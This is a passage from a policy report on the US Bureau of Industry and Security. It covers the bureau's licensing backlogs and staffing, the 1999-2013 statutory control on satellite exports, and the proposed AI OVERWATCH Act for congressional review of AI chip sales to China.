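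The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from several companies that told CSIS their applications for China had reached the final approval stage and were waiting for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders. Licensing officers had already finished their work on them. Companies that sell mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, but only 27 companies answered, and sales to China are harder to review. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 47 percent of companies thought that other export control agencies, such as the Energy Department, kept to their procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 30 percent for BIS. Those agencies review many of the same applications, so the gap suggests that the trouble lies within the bureau.

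The administration disputes most of this. Kessler told his staff in February 2026 that there was no pause, drawing groans, according to people familiar with the meeting. The person who spoke to Bloomberg about the bureau's operations called that account and the one about Lutnick false, and said that tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog. The administration also defends the tighter control. Careful reviews do take longer, and Kessler testified that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licenses before he arrived, even for companies on the Entity List.

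That is a reasonable defense of slow decisions on China, but it does less to explain why licenses for chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the chip industry's figures. The person familiar with operations replied that such chips need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is right, these sales were less routine than the industry implied.

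Staff shortages and holds by senior officials probably cause different delays. The shortage of officers and engineers accounts for much of the rise to 60 days and for long waits before anyone opens an application. The holds better explain the very long waits, especially on sales to China. Public figures do not show how many applications fall into each group.

*H.R. 8289*, a bill in the U.S. House, would require BIS to report how many license applications are at each step, from "received" through "signed off by a Licensing Officer" to "countersigned," with a separate count for those on hold without action. BIS would also have to report the median and average processing times. A backlog at the first step would suggest a lack of staff, while a backlog of applications that officers had signed off but nobody had countersigned would suggest that the officers' superiors were causing the delay.

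### Agents and officers abroad

Most of the added capacity the administration wants is in enforcement. The 2027 request includes nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 per person in the first year, which presumably includes equipment and training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists another 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases.

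BIS has a good case that its agents are overloaded. They handled an average of 26 cases each in 2025, with 19 more leads waiting, which the bureau says is far more than at comparable agencies. Officers abroad are stretched too. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, about a fifth more than in 2023, but only 54 took place before a shipment. With more officers, BIS could visit more buyers before deciding on a license, and such a visit might have found New Matrix's office empty. These visits would also lengthen the review, because they stop the 90-day clock.

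Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS and the courts imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than the $179 million increase he wants for enforcement. But the total depends on a few large cases. One settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Penalties also go to the Treasury, so Congress would still have to fund the agents every year. If Congress judged agents by the fines they brought in, they would have reason to pursue large American companies rather than targets that cannot pay, such as a shell company in Malaysia.

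A more basic objection is that nobody outside BIS can tell whether 669 enforcement positions is the right number. GAO found that the bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that it used a staffing model for its March 2024 estimates, but did not include the model in the material it provided. The bureau then asked for 473 enforcement positions for 2026 and 669 for 2027. Congress could ask for the workload analysis behind those figures before funding all the positions, which would cost little but cause some delay.

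### Twenty-five technical experts

The BIS STRENGTH Act more directly addresses the shortage of chip engineers. Representatives Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, proposed it in January 2026, soon after Trump approved the H200 sales. It would authorize Commerce to appoint 25 "highly qualified technical experts" and offer them competitive pay "within existing federal pay limits," according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. Shreve said export controls work only if the government has experts to enforce them. Kamlager-Dove said the loss of career experts had badly weakened the bureau.

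Hiring 25 experts would cost only about $7.7 million a year, based on the roughly $308,000 per new engineer in the 2027 budget request. They could help set chip limits that a manufacturer cannot get around by blowing a fuse in the chip, and tell license reviewers what a Chinese buyer might do with a given server.

The pay limit is the bill's main weakness. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, tops out at a little under $200,000, and chip companies pay experienced designers much more. The bill might still attract people late in their careers or those who want a few years of public service. People who come from Nvidia or AMD and expect to go back would bring current knowledge but also a conflict of interest, so the bureau would need rules on which files they could handle. Congress could raise the limit for these posts, but would then have to explain to other agencies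 why their engineers earn less.

Twenty-five experts would not replace the roughly 40 people who have left Export Administration. Kamlager-Dove attributes much of the bureau's trouble to its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff." If she is right, new experts could leave for the same reason, even with better pay.

### Data systems

Better computer systems might shorten license processing more per dollar than any new staff position. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified system that the Defense Department runs. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. BIS does not upload these reports to the shared system, so an Energy Department reviewer may not know that a report exists.

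This makes reviews slower as well as less thorough. Officials at the other departments told GAO that they sometimes recommend denying an application just to start the dispute process, because BIS then has to share what it knows. An application that everyone might have approved in the first round goes to the Operating Committee instead.

The same gaps make it hard to check what BIS does after a dispute. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on from seven licenses. They found out only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven, and that those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale.

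In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin modernizing its systems, less than the cost of ten new agents. A complete fix would cost more, and funding BIS alone would not be enough because the Defense Department is responsible for changes to the shared system. Appropriators could fund both Commerce and Defense to build a joint system and set a deadline for it. Wider access to classified reports would still increase the risk of a leak.

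### Multi-year money and license fees

Most agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year, but BIS is already partly exempt. The 2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), lets it keep $94 million of its $235 million, or 40 percent, "until expended." For 2027, the House bill would raise that amount to $180 million, also 40 percent of the total. The Senate draft would leave it at $94 million, or 23 percent.

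Money that does not expire makes it easier to hire people and sign long contracts when Congress passes funding late, as it usually does. The 2026 law came almost four months into the fiscal year. BIS officials told GAO that this kind of volatility discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget request. The bureau has made good use of longer-lasting money in the past. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress gave it $22 million that it could spend until September 2024. BIS created 57 temporary positions and later moved 56 of those hires into vacant permanent jobs.

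Multi-year money costs nothing extra, but it weakens Congress's yearly control over the bureau, since officials with a reserve have less reason to answer appropriators' questions. Such money also gives the bureau some protection from White House attempts to cancel its funding. In a "pocket rescission," the President asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress acts, which cannot work on money with no expiry date.

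License fees would give BIS its own income, but ECRA forbids them, so Congress would have to change the law. The Patent and Trademark Office, which is also part of Commerce, expects to cover its budget of nearly $5 billion from fees in 2026. BIS would need to charge about $2,400 per application to cover what it spent on Export Administration in 2024. Nvidia could easily pay that, but it could deter a small exporter from making a $10,000 sale, so Congress would probably have to exempt small companies or low-value shipments.

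Fees could also violate the constitutional ban on taxing exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo, not the services they used. Courts would probably reject a fee set as a percentage of an H200 order for the same reason, but they would probably allow a flat fee that matched the cost of a review. A more practical worry is that a bureau funded by fees would have an incentive to attract applications and please applicants. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the same fee for denials and approvals.

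### Conditions on the money

Appropriators can also attach conditions to BIS's budget, as the 2026 law does for two other Commerce Department agencies. The International Trade Administration must spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties against China, and the patent office must send the committees a spending plan for any fees above its forecast. The paragraph on BIS sets no spending minimum and requires no spending plan.

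A spending floor for license review would be the simplest addition. It would stop the bureau from moving licensing money into enforcement, where nearly all of the growth has been. A staffing floor would go further, such as a requirement that BIS keep at least 218 people in Export Administration. But without a workforce plan, nobody knows whether 218 is enough, and a fixed number could tie the bureau to its current mix of jobs. A staffing floor also wouldn't set skill requirements, so BIS could meet it with junior hires.

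Reports cost less and give Congress more information, but they take up staff time. Trade lawyer Luciano Racco, who warned that reporting would lengthen reviews, also expects BIS to use the scrutiny to ask for more resources, which could shorten reviews in the long run, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). Appropriators could help BIS get those resources sooner by funding the reports they ask for.

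The harshest condition is to withhold money until the bureau complies. If Congress held back the licensing budget, exporters would suffer because the bureau's leaders were late. Congress could instead hold back part of the budget for the under secretary's office until BIS had published a late annual report or answered a committee's letter. The bill would have to name that office precisely, because the same budget line pays for the staff who keep foreign technology out of American supply chains.

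### Why money may not buy speed

BIS receives more than a hundred applications on an average working day, so Kessler would need about ten hours a day to spend five minutes on each. His computer system presumably lets him pass over most of them, but any application he wants to read has to wait for him. New licensing officers would then get applications to his desk faster, and the queue would form there. The new officers would also need training from experienced colleagues, many of whom have left.

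Congress cannot easily order an under secretary to delegate, but it can discourage officials from holding applications. CSIS suggests that an oversight body monitor the deadlines for each stage through a live dashboard or a quarterly report that omits confidential details. It also recommends that career staff decide routine and low-risk cases. Congress could write the 90-day limit into ECRA and require BIS to notify the two oversight committees of every application that exceeds it and name the official holding it.

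A stronger rule would treat the bureau's silence as approval, as the EAR already treat silence from the other departments. That would be reckless for AI chips going to China, because an overloaded office could approve a large sale by accident. It would be safer for sales to close allies when no reviewing department has objected. An official who wanted to stop such a sale would have to say so and give a reason before the 90 days ran out.

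## Communications satellites, 1999 to 2013: a control written into statute

Congress can also remove a technology from BIS's control. It did so with commercial satellites in October 1998, after American engineers advised China on why one of its rockets had crashed. For the next 14 years, US law treated every American satellite, and every part made for one, as a weapon, whoever was buying it. Congress let the President change this in January 2013, less than a year after the Defense and State Departments reported that the law hurt American companies without noticeably helping national security.

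### The crash investigation

China began launching foreign satellites in 1990 on its Long March rockets, some of which use the same boosters as its intercontinental missiles. *China* (Kan 2002), a report for Congress, lists the launch failures. Rockets exploded in 1992 and 1995, destroying satellites built by Hughes, and another destroyed a satellite built by Loral in February 1996. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the Chinese had found and fixed the fault, so Loral formed a committee of engineers from several satellite companies, including Hughes, to review the Chinese investigation.

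Loral said the Chinese had already traced the crash to a bad solder joint, and that the committee agreed and passed on no significant technology. But the Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause, and that the companies had committed a serious violation by helping without a license. Long March rockets then made more than 20 successful launches in a row, but that record fits either account, since China could have fixed a solder joint on its own.

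In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes, and that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China over its strong opposition. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Six months after the report, Clinton signed a defense act that returned satellite licensing to the State Department.

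The transfer to Commerce probably did not cause the lapse that alarmed Congress. By Loral's own account, it had failed to consult the State Department before sending the committee's report to China. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay State $14 million in a civil settlement, which ended the Justice Department's investigation.

### What the 1998 law fixed

Section 1513 of *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999* moved all satellites and "related items" from the Commerce Control List to the United States Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of weapons, on March 15, 1999. The section had no end date, no waiver and no exception for allies. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the President could reclassify any other dual-use product as it became common, but not a satellite.

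Commerce weighed trade as well as security and had 90 days to act. State had no deadline, assigned fewer people to the work, and looked mainly at security and foreign policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

State's rules also covered American parts in foreign-built satellites. Under Commerce's rules, a foreign manufacturer could normally re-export a satellite without U.S. permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of its value. State required permission if the satellite contained even one American part. Chao (2009), who had co-chaired a CSIS working group on the subject, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* that even a simple bolt became a munition, which people involved in drafting the law said they had not intended.

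Section 1514 dealt more directly with the crash. Americans now needed a State Department license to help investigate a failed foreign launch, and Defense Department officials had to monitor their work. Companies paid for launch monitoring. The section exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies.

These rules did not always match the risk. For launches in Russia, the law required a guard on the table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. It did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers as they discussed modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket. The Defense Department could monitor such talks under other rules, but only at its own expense.

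### License times and lost sales

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) is the main study of the law's effects. BIS ran the study's mandatory survey, and 202 of 274 companies and business units responded. BIS had a stake in the findings because Commerce had lost satellite licensing to State, but the study reports several figures that weaken the case against the law.

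The study measured delay by how long the State Department took to approve technical assistance agreements, which American companies needed before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The average approval took 52 days in 2003 and 106 in 2006. The survey did not cover the years before 1999, so it cannot show how much delay the law added. Applications rose by 37 percent between 2003 and 2006, which may explain some of the increase in approval time.

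Congress also reviewed the largest sales. One company said this added at least two months and brought the average review to six months. Another said some customers would not sign a contract until Congress had approved the sale, but the government would not notify Congress until there was a contract.

The delay and paperwork seldom changed the outcome. Officials denied less than 1 percent of the surveyed companies' applications over the four years. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licenses for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without adding conditions, added conditions to 4 percent, and denied or returned about six applications.

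Companies in the survey estimated that the State Department's licensing process cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. That was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, because the US government and domestic customers bought most of what it made. But it was equal to about a sixth of the companies' actual foreign sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on a survey of a much larger group. Of 3,780 respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products, and 35 percent of those said they had lost sales because of it. Respondents chose from ranges of dollar values, and BIS added up the low ends and then the high ends to estimate a total loss of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. That is $250 million to $500 million a year, less than in the first survey.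 More than 70 percent of the companies that answered an Aerospace Industries Association survey reported lost sales, according to SpaceNews, but the association was campaigning for looser controls.

These surveys could not show whether a company would have won the sale under Commerce's rules, and companies that wanted the law changed had reason to give high estimates.

The costs fell hardest on small suppliers. Complying with export controls cost the largest companies about 1 percent of their foreign sales and the makers of simple parts and materials 6 to 8 percent. Some stopped trying to export. One company told BIS that it had turned down a Canadian order for satellite magnets because it could not tell whether the rules covered them, even though the customer had said they did not.

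### Satellites without American parts

Foreign manufacturers could avoid the State Department's rules by not buying American parts. They advertised these products as "ITAR-free," after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern munitions exports. In the 2007 study, over a third of companies reported that such products had affected them. A French manufacturer, for example, designed the American components out of a star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. Respondents to the later BIS survey mentioned ITAR-free products 71 times, and one called American companies "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

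Satellites built without American components also weakened the law's effect on China. The European operator Eutelsat ordered one and booked it on a Long March rocket for 2010, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. China's bid was up to 40 percent lower than its Western competitors'. The law could keep American satellites off Chinese rockets, but China still got the business and launch experience.

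Young (2009), another co-chair of the CSIS group, told a House committee in *Record Testimony* that American controls had also given India a motive to develop its own space program. He conceded that other countries would eventually have built up their space industries anyway, but argued that the controls made this happen sooner. The group drew on the 2007 survey as well as interviews, and several members came from companies that sold satellites or parts, so its findings are not a fully independent check.

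### Market share before and after

The Air Force study divided its data into periods before, during and after the change. The first row of the table uses the satellite industry's own revenue reports, which begin in 1996. The other two rows use satellite counts from the Federal Aviation Administration's launch records.

| US share of | Before (1994–98) | Transition (1999–2001) | After (2002–06) |
|---|---|---|---|
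| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the law's effect. In the late 1990s American companies built dozens of small satellites for telephone networks in low orbit, such as Iridium and Globalstar. That work raised the American share just before the law changed, then ran out. The third row counts only the large satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, which are a better guide to competitiveness, according to the study. In that row, the American share fell by 10 points, about half as much as in the other two.

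Even those 10 points are hard to attribute to the law. A satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, so customers had probably ordered many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 before the law took effect. Six of the 10 points had been lost by then.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s also ended in a bust, and Chao said the industry was still recovering in 2007. European governments invested directly in commercial satellite designs, and European companies introduced three new models in five years, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. The surveyed companies also blamed "buy European" policies and their own higher costs. American rocket companies' share of the commercial launch market fell from 40 to 20 percent, mainly because competitors charged less.

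The law probably reduced American companies' sales and helped their European competitors, but nobody has shown how much of the American loss of market share it caused. The evidence that buyers chose designs that avoided American parts is more convincing than the market figures, because companies could name the products and customers.

### Why the repeal took 14 years

Three early bills to loosen the law failed. A House bill in 2000 would have returned communications satellites to Commerce, and another in 2001 would have done so while letting State and Defense review every application. A 2004 bill would only have let companies give marketing information to close allies without a license. Kan describes a further House bill that would have returned satellites to Commerce except for exports to China. Congress passed much the same compromise about a decade later.

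The law had no end date, which probably explains much of the delay. Supporters of change had to get a bill through both chambers and signed, while opponents only had to prevent a vote. The Air Force study did not appear until eight years after the transfer. Members also had little to gain from voting to relax a control that Congress had adopted because of China.

Asking the security departments seems to have helped. In the defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress told Defense and State to assess the risk of taking satellites off the munitions list. They gave an interim assessment in 2011 and a final one in April 2012, and recommended returning communications satellites without classified components, and less capable imaging satellites, to Commerce's control. The departments had an interest in recovering the President's authority, but Defense would have taken the blame if the change had helped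 an adversary.

The House included a satellite provision in its defense bill that spring. The Space Review reported that some people still doubted reform would pass that year because earlier attempts had failed. Negotiators finished the compromise in December, and President Obama signed it on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*.

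After the repeal, the President still had to certify that each change was in the national security interest and complete a review by several agencies before any satellites could move to Commerce's control, according to LexBlog's summary. State and Commerce proposed new rules in May 2013, and BIS was still describing the changes as proposals in February 2014.

### What Congress kept for China

Congress restored the President's authority over satellite export controls on the condition that no satellite he released from them would go to China, directly or indirectly. The condition also covered North Korea, according to Liang (2012) in *Satellite Controls*, and state sponsors of terrorism, according to SpaceNews.

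The two departments had already worked out how to treat China and the allies differently. Most exports to the 36 partner countries would need no license. For China, officials would presume that license applications should be denied, and they would drop the 25 percent allowance. A European satellite with a single American connector designed for satellites would therefore need a license to go to China, which Washington would probably refuse. Europeans could sell the same satellite almost anywhere else without American permission.

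Defense and State also wanted to keep the monitors. They argued that a country learns more from talking to American engineers than from taking apart a satellite. That argument supports the part of the 1998 law that responded directly to the crash. They asked only to be able to send monitors where the risk was greatest and to charge companies for the monitoring.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

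The satellite control outlasted the conditions that justified it. By 2012 foreign companies sold equivalents of many of the satellites on the munitions list, but no official could take one off the list. A performance limit for chips could go out of date even sooner if Congress wrote it into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar changes to its limits for at least 24 months.

Buyers would also look for ways around a chip statute, as European satellite makers did when they switched suppliers to avoid the 1998 law. Chip makers could redesign their products, as Nvidia did to stay under BIS's limits.

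The comparison with AI chips is weaker on foreign substitutes. European companies already built communications satellites in the 1990s, so customers who disliked American rules could buy elsewhere. AI chip buyers have fewer options because the United States and its allies still dominate the supply chain, as Khawam points out. Removing American parts would not necessarily free a chip from American rules, because BIS claims authority over some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But American companies also had a large lead in satellites in 1998, and Beijing is already pushing its companies toward domestic chips.

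The threat also differs, because Congress feared that satellite exports would teach China how to make better missiles, and nobody can take back that knowledge. The main concern with AI chips is how many China gets. A control that lasts only a few years could still be worthwhile, even if Chinese manufacturers eventually catch up, because it would limit China's computing power in the meantime.

Much of the damage to the satellite industry came from applying the same law to every country. Allied countries bought 73 percent of American space exports in the years the Air Force study covered. Chip controls that apply only to China would not put trade with allies at risk, but a worldwide license requirement like the AI Diffusion Rule's could. If Congress wants to put a chip control into law, a ban on sales to China with an expiration date would be safer, because supporters would have to make the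 case for renewing it.

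## The AI OVERWATCH Act: review of chip licenses on the model of arms sales

Congress may soon write limits on AI chips into statute, as it once did for satellites. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, eleven days after President Trump approved H200 sales to China. It would make BIS show Congress each license for an advanced AI chip bound for China before issuing it, and would forbid licenses for the most powerful chips. House and Senate leaders have agreed to include a version in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. As of December 5, 2026, neither chamber had voted on the defense bill.

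### The version the House committee passed

Mast modeled the bill's review of chip licenses on the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major weapons sales since 1976. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) lists a congressional review among the bill's main provisions but no outright ban. The bill as introduced covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). On January 21, 2026, the committee voted 42 to 2 to approve a version with both a review and a ban.

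The bill sorts data center chips into two classes, a step that Khawam describes as going beyond the arms sales law. BIS may license "covered" chips after notifying Congress, but it must refuse every application for "restricted" ones. Mast offered the bill again in June as an amendment to the House defense bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the limits.

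| Class | Main limits | Examples | What BIS must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more, or less with high density, or memory speed of 1,400 GB/s or more | H20, H200, AMD's MI325X | Notify Congress at least 30 days before approval |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more, or density of 21 or more | Nvidia's B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Deny, with no waiver |
| Restricted as new products | First marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or less with high density | Future chips | Deny, with no waiver |

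The rule for new products is meant to stop companies from designing chips to fit under the limits. Half of a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the 21,000 limit, but BIS could not license it because it would be new. However, the rule ignores memory speed, so it would not catch a copy of the H20, the chip that inspired it. A copy launched in 2027, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, would again sit just under every limit for new products, and BIS could license it after notifying Congress.

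The license requirement would apply to buyers in China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rule on headquarters and parent companies would put into statute BIS's 2023 limit on Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. The State Department could add other arms-embargoed countries. BIS could not issue a general license covering many sales at once.

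Every existing license for these sales would end on the day the bill became law. BIS would then have to deny new applications within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for staying ahead of China. The June text sets no deadline for the plan, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted.

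The bill's limits would stay fixed for 24 months after Congress receives the plan. After that, BIS could change them if the departments that review licenses approved the change by majority vote, BIS consulted Congress for 30 days, and the change would not harm national security. The freeze would mainly prevent BIS from loosening controls, because BIS could still use its ordinary powers to control weaker chips.

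The bill would loosen controls on American cloud companies that BIS designates as trusted, letting them send chips to most countries without a license if they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent, screen its customers, and undergo yearly audits or attest to its compliance. The apparent aim is to get American data centers into partner countries before Chinese ones arrive. BIS's November rule already exempts many American-owned buyers, so the bill's exemption would matter less now than it would have in January.

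### What BIS would have to certify

Along with each notice, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license, including the buyer, the number of chips and the conditions. It would also have to certify that:

- enforceable safeguards would keep the buyer from helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations
- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or parts for American users
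- the sale would not harm the US lead over China in installed computing power
- the sale would not harm national security.

These certifications could block more sales than any vote in Congress. The first requires BIS to state that the government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported China's military, even indirectly. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is such information, and companies now on it accounted for 31 percent of the chips in the released license records. The certification on computing power is even harder to make, because every H200 that reaches China narrows the American lead slightly.

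If officials read these requirements literally, they would approve almost nothing. But the bill sets no penalty for a generous reading, and BIS has already accepted applications that rated every sale as low risk. The committees would at least have the supporting analysis and could ask the officials who signed it to defend it at a hearing.

### From the committee to the defense bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren led a companion bill in the spring. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept nearly all of the House text but dropped the clause on blocking a license by joint resolution. The omission matters less than it might seem, because Congress can pass a law against a particular sale at any time and the House text did not create a faster way to do it.

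In July the senators got a version into a package of amendments to the Senate defense bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes a softer measure, in which BIS no longer has to certify that the buyer has no military ties or that the sale preserves the American lead. BIS would certify that a sale does not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized users remote access. Exporters already have to make similar certifications to BIS under the January rule, which Banks says the bill codifies.

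| Provision | House committee, January | Senate bill, spring | Senate defense bill, July | Final defense bill, as reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information to Congress before a license | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | Certification, no period given | Not reported |
| Clause on blocking by joint resolution | Yes | No | Not in Banks's summary | Not reported |
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | No end date | No end date | 18 months | At least 18 months, or permanent |
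| Cancellation of existing licenses | Yes | Yes | Not in Banks's summary | Not reported |
| Limits locked for 24 months | Yes | Yes | Not in Banks's summary | Not reported |
| Exemption for trusted US firms | Yes | Yes | Not in Banks's summary | Not reported |
| Remote access | No | No | Part of the certification | Separate provisions against it |

Senate Democrats voted on July 14 against opening debate on the defense bill, citing the Iran war and the cost. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under debate rules that tied the bill to a contested voter ID measure. The House version had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Only negotiations over a final bill could restore the Senate's language.

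November's scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed gave the negotiators a reason to add chip restrictions. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues credit the episode with adding momentum to the bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding the restrictions. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

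Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval on December 3, shortly before he opened the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Huang. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the talks, that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes." The final version includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Negotiators had not published the text at the time of her report, so some of the most important questions, such as whether existing H200 licenses would end, have no public answer yet.

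Reports also conflict on how long the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the updated bill would ban their sale to China permanently, while Eastland reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. In the House text and the Senate's spring bill, the ban has no end date, but after 24 months BIS could raise the limits and allow stronger chips. If negotiators only shortened that period to 18 months, both descriptions would be fair.

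Banks's office, however, wrote in July that his version "extends" Trump's prohibition "for 18 months," which suggests that the ban would expire. A Punchbowl News item in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) likewise reported that the Senate had cut the ban from two years to 18 months. Eastland's account is newer than Lau and colleagues' and concerns the version the leaders accepted, so 18 months is the safer estimate of how long a ban Congress would guarantee. A ban beginning in December 2026 would end in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office.

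The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the President's signature. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign because the bill funds things he wants, including the war in Iran. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. A veto over the chip provision is unlikely because he has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China.

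### One H200 application, from notice to override

Suppose the House committee's version were law and the freeze on licenses had ended. Nvidia applies to sell 75,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and BIS decides to approve. If Congress objects, the dates could run like this:

1. Monday, February 1, 2027: BIS sends the two committees its notice and certifications. It cannot issue the license before March 3.
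2. February 4: a member introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. The resolution may name the buyer and the number and type of chips, but no other licensing information.
3. February 18: both chambers have passed the same text, and it reaches the President.
4. March 2: the President, who has ten days excluding Sundays, vetoes it on the last day.
5. March 2: both chambers override the veto that same day. The bill's blocking clause covers only a resolution enacted before March 3.

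Even this timetable is optimistic. Both chambers usually take off the week of Presidents' Day, which would begin on February 15. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and the House text does not waive that requirement for chip resolutions. The arms sales law, by contrast, lets a single senator force a vote on a disapproval resolution.

Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against a Republican president. The 42–2 committee vote shows that many Republicans support reviewing chip sales, but voting to override Trump on a particular sale would be much harder for them.

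A joint resolution enacted in April, after the deadline, would still be law and could stop chips that had not yet left. Months passed before the first H200 licenses led to any shipments, so Congress might well have had time.

The clause also works badly in summer. BIS must give 60 days' notice instead of 30 if it notifies Congress between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. But the deadline for enacting a resolution is still 30 days, so Congress could lose its power to block under the clause before it returned from recess.

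### Fifty years of arms sale reviews

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove arms sales, according to Khawam, but none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but did not override Trump's vetoes.

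The record understates the review's effect, because the government often changes or delays a sale before Congress votes. Reagan removed Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win votes. Most of this bargaining takes place in private. Before the State Department formally notifies Congress of a major sale, it gives the committees a confidential preview, which typically lasts 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings and question why the buyer needs the weapons. If a chairman or ranking member places a "hold," the department generally does not send the formal notice until it has addressed the objection.

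No law requires the executive branch to respect a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, leaving a joint resolution as the committees' only formal recourse. Presidents have mostly respected holds because doing so avoids public fights that could embarrass a friendly government, and because they know Congress could replace the practice with something stricter. After the first Trump administration used emergency powers to bypass review of the 2019 Saudi sales, members of both parties threatened to abolish those powers.

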